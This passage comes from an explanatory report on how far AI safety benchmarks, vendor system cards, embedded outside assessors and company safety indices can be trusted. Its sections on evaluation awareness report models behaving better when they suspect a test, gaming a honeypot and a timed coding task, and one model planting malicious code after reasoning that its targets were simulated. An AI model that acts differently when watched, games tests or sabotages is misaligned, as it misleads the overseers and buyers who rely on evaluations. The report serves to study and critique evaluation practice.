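| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The table includes QuALITY because researchers had used it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Scores correlated with the computing power used in training about as strongly as with capability, which suggests that a developer could have raised many of these scores by spending more on computers.

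Scores on jailbreak tests and most bias tests did not closely follow capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to follow capability, while tests of how it behaves may not, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlation. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, has two halves. In the ambiguous half, the text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, and a biased model falls back on a stereotype. The correlation with capability was −37.3%. In the other half, the text contains the answer, so it mostly tests reading, and the correlation was 76.8%. The BBQ paper had made that difference clear, but Google DeepMind still reported the second half as a safety result.

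Sometimes the formula causes the problem. A well-calibrated model is right 60% of the time when it expresses 60% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right and 0 for wrong), so lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence, then:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

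A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the first term measures calibration error. A second model that is right 90% of the time and always states 99% confidence is overconfident, but it gets a much better score of about 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that uses only the calibration part had a correlation of 20.1%.

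A safety gain can be real even when the safety score correlates highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for patients, whatever the reason. Well-funded developers may also be better at both capability and safety training, which would produce a correlation even if the two kinds of work were separate. The study's stronger point is that buyers who favor a high TruthfulQA score are mostly rewarding developers for something they would have done anyway. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

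The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models included Llama 2 and Mixtral. The closest newer check, by Wang, Han and colleagues, isn't a direct repeat. It covered up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They found that how closely safety scores tracked capability depended on the scoring formula, even within one benchmark. On R-Judge, the F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation was 0.85 when they had tested only nine models, which is a good reason to distrust correlations from small groups.

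More capable models can also look worse. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, the more capable models in the study tended to behave worse (correlation −0.44).

FAR.AI's warning that a model can look safe because it isn't very capable applies to AgentHarm, which measures how much of each harmful task an agent completes. Its score doesn't count refusals separately, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, had the best score, 0.89 out of 1. That may reflect both refusal and incompetence, and a buyer can't tell from the score how much is due to each.

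### Models that recognise a test

Test recognition, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. It matters to a ranking if the model then behaves differently. Let *r* be the share of test runs that a model recognises. The leaderboard will show:

measured cheating = *r* × cheating when it recognises a test + (1 − *r*) × cheating when it doesn't

Suppose Model A cheats in 10% of runs whether or not it recognises a test. Model B cheats in 30% of runs in ordinary work but only 5% when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured cheating rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The two models tie on the leaderboard, although B would cheat three times as often in a customer's ordinary work.

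Current models consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

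That figure measures how often the possibility of being tested came up during a test, not how often the model was sure, whether it acted differently, or how often it has the same suspicion during real work. If the model suspected a test nearly all the time, including during real work, its test results could still be a fair guide to its behavior.

Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to check audit transcripts for signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found strong signs of this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this reduces its confidence in its own assessment, but cheema objects that the company says almost nothing about which way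 the choices changed or by how much. This is a serious gap for a buyer, because the test will overstate a model's safety if the model becomes more careful when tested and understate it if the model becomes careless.

Counting how often a model mentions a test can miss most of the cases in which it recognizes one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes earlier UK AISI testing in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. A publisher that threw out every run in which the model mentioned being tested would have removed very few of the runs in which it recognized the test.

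### Does recognition make models behave better?

The most worrying result for leaderboards comes from a small experiment on cheating in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). The task was a honeypot, a job with a tempting shortcut planted in it. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

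Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most environments of a benchmark that peralice's team was developing, but it did cheat on a less artificial programming task, by doing extra work outside the part of the program that the test timed. This suggests that it may be good at avoiding obvious traps without being equally honest elsewhere. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the most revealing change to the prompt from earlier experiments, and calls the results very tentative. They are a reason to ask whether Fable 5.2's 4.1% on Gray Swan's cheating test is too low, but they don't show that it is.

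In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models and changed only the framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the answer cut this to 13.2%, as expected if models behave more safely when they recognize a test. But telling them that the situation was real cut it slightly further, to 12.2%. Either statement may have made the models take the request more seriously.

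In one experiment by Nayan and colleagues, a DeepSeek model firmly refused 16.5% of requests presented as real and 10.7% of the same requests presented as hypothetical. A test that seems hypothetical to a model could therefore make the model look less safe than it is. The researchers conclude instead that test results overstate how safe models are in use, but their data don't really support that.

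OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared tests with real use in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studying how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true aim or a false one changed its results substantially, in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong aim for the test.

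This result also affects rankings, because an agent that is better at guessing what a test is for may rank above one that is equally careful at work. A developer has an interest in finding that its products behave better in use than in tests, so it would help if outsiders could repeat the comparison, but they would need records of real use, which the developers hold.

Models can also behave worse when they believe a situation is artificial. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.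 They advise evaluators to count such conduct as important evidence even if the model seems to think no real people are involved.

Newer Claude models behaved better in that scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test was responsible. Both organisations have far more access than any buyer, so a buyer won't be able to tell which explanation is right from a rank on a public leaderboard.

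The developers acknowledge the problem. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses test awareness as part of the question of whether fixed tests predict behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI also monitors its models in training and in use, and has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly.

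### Gains that hold up against new attacks

Some safety improvements hold up against attacks that developers haven't seen. The best figure comes from UK AISI's expert testers, who invent and adapt attacks as they go instead of working through a fixed list. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an increase of about 40 times.

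A developer that had only memorised a list of known tricks would be unlikely to achieve that. But the testers eventually got through, and the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from training the model and how much from filters. FAR.AI's results are similar, since two of the four models it tested withstood its automated attacks.

Some evidence also suggests that a good result on one safety test predicts a good result on another. Wang, Han and colleagues compared 19 models on AgentHarm and on a separate set of 50 forbidden requests disguised with three jailbreak techniques. After they controlled for general knowledge, the correlation was 0.72. This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.17 to 0.97, but a model that had only learned AgentHarm's tasks would have had no advantage on the second test.

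The agreement doesn't extend to every kind of safety. Across 18 models, AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with how well models recognized harmless records as safe on R-Judge. An early look at seven models had suggested a strong trade-off (−0.64), but it disappeared when the researchers added more models. A buyer can reasonably take a good AgentHarm score as a hint that a model resists jailbreaks, but not that it can judge risk.

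Young's results for safety filters were also mixed. Some filters caught about as many of the new harmful prompts as of the public ones, but others caught far fewer of the new ones.

None of this proves that training for a particular benchmark made a model safer against unseen attacks. For that, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, only one of them with material aimed at the benchmark, and then try both on attacks that someone devised afterwards. The useful figure would be the share of the improvement that carries over:

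share carried over = improvement on new attacks / improvement on the benchmark

If the extra training cut the attack success rate by 30 percentage points on the benchmark and by 15 on new attacks, half of the improvement carried over. A share near zero would mean the developer had mostly trained the model for the benchmark.

### Signs of real improvement

Outsiders can rarely run that experiment, but they can look for differences between a developer's old and new models.

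| What to compare | Suggests real improvement | Suggests a better score only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests on the same subject | More harmful ones refused, as many harmless ones answered | More of both refused |
| Published attacks and ones devised after release | Both work less often | Only the published ones work less often |
| The service with and without its filter | Better in both cases | Better only with a filter that the buyer won't have |
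| Models of similar general capability | Safer than its equals | No safer than its equals |
| The same task with and without a notice that it is a test | Low rates of bad conduct in both | Low rates only with the notice |

No single comparison in the table is enough. For example, a model could pass the last one because it recognised the test even without the notice. For the first, a publisher needs new harmless questions about as often as new harmful ones, or developers can train for the harmless ones too.

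A new model may also look safer than an old one because testers attacked it 10 times and the old one 100 times. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends fixing the number of attack attempts in advance and tracking exact model versions over time.

The most direct sign that a model is safer would be fewer failures in real work. A company that runs two agents on its build servers could count how often each one deletes a file it shouldn't have touched, and see whether the agent with the better safety score does so less often. If one agent deletes such a file in 1% of jobs and the other in 2%, the company would have to check more than 2,000 jobs per agent to be reasonably sure of noticing the difference.

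## How reliable are the safety results that vendors report themselves?

A vendor's own safety results are a reasonable guide to whether its new model is safer than its last one, as long as it keeps its tests the same, but a poor guide to how the model compares with rivals, because each vendor picks its own tests, settings and comparisons. Outside assessors have started to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and one of them has questioned a claim that Anthropic published. But the companies can still keep some evidence out of the assessors' reports, and neither California nor the EU requires vendors to run the same tests.

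### What a vendor decides when it writes a system card

Developers report their own tests of a new model in system cards. These grew out of model cards, which describe a single model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the grounds that risk depends on the whole product, not just the model. A typical system card covers what the model can do, how it responds to harmful requests, how it behaves as an agent and what outside testers found.

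Vendors choose which test results to report. If a vendor runs ten tests with some random variation in the results, a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one will score better on about five of them by chance. A model card with only those five would show improvement on every test. Readers can't rule out this kind of selection unless the vendor committed to a list of tests beforehand, though the example doesn't show that vendors do it.

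The vendor also chooses which version to test. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early checkpoints (copies saved during development) of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. A result from an early checkpoint may not hold for the model customers use.

Safety results also depend on the test settings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes letting cybersecurity and biosafety testers try models both with and without safeguards. A card that gives only one of the two results should make clear which.

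The number of attack attempts can matter even more. A vendor that reports how often a single attempt succeeds will look much safer than one that reports how often at least one of 15 succeeds, even if their models are equally easy to break.

Finally, the vendor decides whether to compare its model with a competitor's, with its own previous model or with nothing at all.

Researchers have proposed templates to make these choices visible. *EvalCards* (2025) asks developers to report the benchmark, metric and prompting configuration with each score so that others can repeat the test. It also points out that a claim to support many languages doesn't show which ones the developer tested. For example, a Polish bank would learn little about its Polish-language chatbot from a refusal rate measured in English.

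*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a volunteer-run project, scores how complete a vendor's report is. The score would expose missing details, but a vendor could get full marks for describing a test that no other vendor uses.

### Two cards that can't be compared

Two cards from 2026 show why buyers may struggle to compare vendors' safety results: the results cover different things, and each compares a model with others from the same company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, contributed to OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared Sol with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release checkpoints of Sol. Apollo's *Scheming research* describes tests for strategic deception, sabotage and in-context scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal during a task. One safety result in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 is how often the safety classifiers block harmless requests, and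 the company compared Fable 5.1 with its own Fable 5 and Opus 5.

A buyer can't use these results to choose between Sol and Fable 5.1, because one measures a model's conduct and the other measures a filter's mistakes. Each result also compares a model only with others from the same company. Even if Sol is more honest than earlier OpenAI models and Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5, a buyer still wouldn't know which of the two is more honest or has fewer false alarms.

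Even if vendors tested for the same behaviour, their results might not be comparable. Suppose one vendor reports that its new model commits sabotage in 4% of runs, down from 8% for its previous model, while another reports a fall from 3% to 2%. The first model improved more and the second has the lower rate, but the second could still be more dangerous if its vendor used scenarios less likely to provoke sabotage.

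### How many tests vendors had in common

When Stanford launched HELM Safety in November 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues checked whether developers or the benchmarks' creators had already published results on its five benchmarks for the 24 models they were about to test. Of the 120 possible results, only 17 (14%) existed, and another nine covered an earlier version of the model.

Thirteen of the models had no results, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1. Even the most widely used of the five tests, the over-refusal test XSTest, had current results for only five models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo had three results each, but XSTest was the only test they shared. All three models with results on AnthropicRedTeam, a benchmark built from Anthropic's data, were Anthropic's own.

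Outside testing didn't always help. Kaiyom and colleagues complained that the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, had reported results for five models without naming them.

No similar count seems to exist for models from late 2026, but people who work on evaluation still describe the same problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that others could cleanly verify or refute. Companies do report results on various alignment benchmarks, but Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

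According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman warned in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Solaiman also warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of its harness, the software that turns it into an agent. A better harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so two vendors' scores on the same agent test would not be comparable if each used its own harness.

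For now, a buyer who wants the same safety test on several vendors' models will usually have to get it from a leaderboard.

### When an outsider checks the figure

The best check would be for an outsider to repeat a vendor's test on the same model version with the same settings. This is difficult when the vendor keeps its test private or tested a version it never released. Outsiders usually measure something similar instead, and their figure can appear to contradict the vendor's even when it doesn't.

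The UK AI Security Institute put test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2 at 96%, and Anthropic put it at 43%. Both figures could be right, because the institute counted every time the possibility of a test came up, while Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the suspicion seemed to have affected a real choice.

A more direct disagreement concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research could leave less time to find problems in each new model, so the company covers this in its risk reports. In August 2026 it said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above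 two.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version. It calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public statement's "less than two". The public wording was accurate on that figure, but few readers would have guessed that the speed-up was so close to two.

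In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of a common capability index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Even an independent team with inside data had a lot of freedom in how to calculate one number, and a vendor reporting its own results has at least as much.

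These figures show that a vendor's summary can be true and still leave out something important. They measure the pace of progress, though, so they don't show whether vendors report refusal or cheating rates accurately.

Outside review can also change what a vendor publishes. After reviewing the same section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in the ways discussed in the review.

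Rival vendors can also run their own safety tests on each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 came out as better aligned than one of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic said that designing such tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", and that no single team could explore all the useful ideas. If vendors did this for every major release, buyers would at least have results for two companies' models on the same tests.

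### Who now works inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories of sensitive information that it set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

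Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR's earlier, more restrictive terms with Anthropic let the company redact any part of the review or stop METR from publishing it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with four organisations. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a new jailbreak, which criminals could use immediately, but harder to justify for a finding that gives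 attackers no help, especially as customers can move to new models within months.

The terms differ by assessor. The table combines descriptions from METR, EconoTimes, Bot Mutiny, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor and company | What it examines | Payment | Limits on what it can publish |
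|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, including from AI-driven research | None, but free tokens | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Not stated | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Not stated | As above, and OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
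| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs | As above, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Not stated | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Transluce's assignment is the most relevant to system cards, because Transluce will review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task). The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve the staff. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, but the public version may be redacted.

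Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't ask it to remove findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

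Critics say OpenAI promised more than this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Staff conversations often reveal problems that an assessor wouldn't have thought to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees beyond those it has already approved.

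Even with full access, these assessments wouldn't produce a ranking, because METR is the only organisation on the list that works at both companies, and it is examining different things at each.

### Payment, access and independence

An assessor can become dependent on a vendor that pays it, as critics have long said of credit rating agencies. In 2025, OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. But an assessor that wants more work still has a reason to avoid annoying the client. OpenAI also required assessors to get its written approval before publishing research from the work, according to contract extracts it published at the time.

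METR and Transluce avoid much of this problem by refusing fees. They do accept free tokens and computing, which have some value but don't fund salaries.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

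Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but a team that uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools may not be operationally independent.

The argument for giving evaluators private access is that they couldn't do the job without it. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. The dispute over the factor of two supports this argument, since an outsider with only the public report couldn't have known about the private estimate. METR also says one of its employees found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

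METR published a less comfortable conclusion than Anthropic did, which counts in its favour. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the pace of the company's progress. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements of this kind.

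The embedded assessors probably help buyers more by checking a vendor's candour than by showing which model to choose. If METR finds that a company's public claims match its private evidence, the rest of the company's card becomes somewhat more believable.

### What the law makes vendors publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and is strictest for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of those risks, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

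SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent that deletes another team's files and a chatbot that gives a parent bad medical advice both fall far below that threshold. Vendors may test for such failures, but the law doesn't require them to publish the results.

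The law also doesn't specify a benchmark, number of attempts or format for the results. One developer could have biologists question its model while another runs a multiple-choice test, and both could comply. Developers can also redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, though they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, may be the most useful part for buyers. It makes a developer's claims more credible, but doesn't make them easier to compare with a rival's.

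Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must give regulators a detailed report on each of their most advanced models, including the results of their risk evaluations. They need to publish a summary only where it is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and the summary can describe the results at a high level and leave out sensitive commercial information.

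Regulators in Brussels may therefore be able to compare vendors in ways customers can't, although the code also lets each developer choose suitable tests. The AI Act entitles companies that build products on a model to documentation of its capabilities and limitations. A hospital software firm could learn from this what a model is bad at, but the Act doesn't require the developer to include a refusal rate, or to measure it the same way as its competitors.

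## Have published safety ratings made products safer?

Some published ratings have made products safer. Carmakers strengthened their cars after poor crash test results, and cars with better results protect people better in real crashes. But report cards on heart surgery seem to have left sicker patients worse off, and a well-known finding that restaurant hygiene grades prevented illness hasn't held up. In AI, one index got companies to publish more about their models, but there is no good evidence yet that a ranking has made a model safer.

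### Four report cards on AI companies

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies four times since December 2024, so its index is a good place to look for change. Competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, and the institute hopes to counter this with "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

For each edition, the outside experts grade every company in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0. The table combines the overall scores from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

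| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
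| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The average score of the six companies that appear in every edition improved over a year from 1.25 to 1.57 and then 1.74, but slipped to 1.63 in the latest edition. The average for all companies fell more sharply between the last two editions, from 1.56 to 1.27, partly because Mistral joined with the lowest score.

Some of these changes may have little to do with the companies. The first edition used 42 indicators, the third 35 and the fourth 37. One domain, "Transparency & Communication", later became "Information Sharing". OpenAI's grade there rose from D- to B in a year, and Anthropic's from D+ to A-. Both companies may have become more open, but such large jumps suggest that the institute also changed what it was measuring.

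The experts changed too. Seven people graded the first edition and six graded the second, and only four of the original seven were still on the panel in July 2026. The institute lets the experts decide how much each indicator matters, and not every expert grades every domain. Suppose four experts grade each domain, and a newcomer who grades a full letter lower replaces one of them. Every company's score would drop by 0.25, even if no company had changed anything. By comparison, Anthropic's score has stayed within a range of 0.03 since July 2025.

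Letter grades can make a tiny change look important. The institute appears to round down to the nearest grade, so OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. (The results chapter of the 2026 report still gives it a C+.)

### Better paperwork, weaker promises

Meta seems the company most likely to have responded to the index, since its score has risen in every edition. Between December 2025 and July 2026, it climbed from sixth place to fourth. Its grades improved in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, which depend heavily on what a company publishes or tells the institute. But its grade for current harms, the domain most closely tied to how its products behave, fell from D+ to D-.

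That fall may also be partly due to new criteria. In 2026 the institute added two indicators to the domain, one covering serious incidents and how the company responded, and the other covering military use. A reviewer pointed to a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. Meta's higher overall place still doesn't show that its products became safer.

A company can also earn credit just by answering the institute's survey, which is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Cumming (December 2025) celebrated in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. Meta answered the 2026 survey, but xAI, which had answered earlier ones, did not. xAI's grade for information sharing fell from C to D, and its overall rank fell from fourth to seventh. The missing survey can't explain the whole drop,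 because xAI also did worse in risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

The index's limited influence is clearest in what happened after several of the companies pledged to stop developing any model that became too dangerous to handle safely. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Anthropic once promised to pause on its own if a model crossed certain thresholds, but will now consider pausing only if its competitors do the same. According to Nong, OpenAI attached similar conditions, while Google DeepMind and Meta dropped their pledges.

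One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet the grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B- between the last two editions. The panel judged it the most detailed framework, with defined thresholds, a responsible officer and outside reviews. That may be a fair overall judgement, but it means a company can weaken its most demanding promise and still get a better grade for the framework that contained it.

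The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, thinks companies feel trapped. He told Krishan that if one stopped, it would lose its business to competitors. This plausibly explains why a C+ didn't protect the pledges, though the institute has an interest in the argument because Tegmark wants binding safety standards for everyone. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly interprets the results as a sign that a voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. The grades don't show what the companies would have promised without an index.

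The institute also relies mostly on public information and can't independently check what companies report. So it can't always tell a company that does little about safety from one that does a lot but doesn't disclose it.

### A transparency score that rose and fell

There is better evidence that Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index changed what AI companies do. It uses 100 indicators, worth one point each, to score how much companies disclose about their models, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power they used and how they tested for risks. The researchers launched it in October 2023 hoping that comparing companies with their competitors "will motivate them to improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

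| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' search of public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies and the researchers' search for six |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as six months earlier, but this time the researchers asked each company to submit a report. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company scored in both years disclosed some. Some companies also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

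The cause is unusually clear here because the companies put the new information in documents they wrote for the index. Without the index, they would probably not have published all of it at that time. But some points were easy to earn. Several companies gained points on data labour by clarifying that they hadn't used any, which is useful to know but didn't require them to treat anyone better.

The average then fell to about 41 in the 2025 edition. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores dropped:

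| Company | Change in points, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

The researchers rewrote many indicators and added new ones on how companies acquire data, how customers use the models and how companies monitor them after release. They also graded some companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored 14. Mistral and Anthropic submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves. A company that stops submitting reports can lose points even if it tells the public as much as before.

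Some of the decline was real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top three companies, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training. In 2025, it disclosed none of these. Wan and colleagues describe other cases where a company stopped disclosing information. So companies did respond to the index, but a company that scored well one year could still disclose less the next.

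Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, placed in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies care enough about their reputation to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a public ranking can push the worst companies towards the average without giving the rest much reason to improve.

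An index can also influence companies through the law. Wan and colleagues report that lawmakers drew on the first edition for the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act. If a company ignores a low score, a regulator might still require it to publish the same information a few years later.

### Has a ranking made a developer fix a safeguard?

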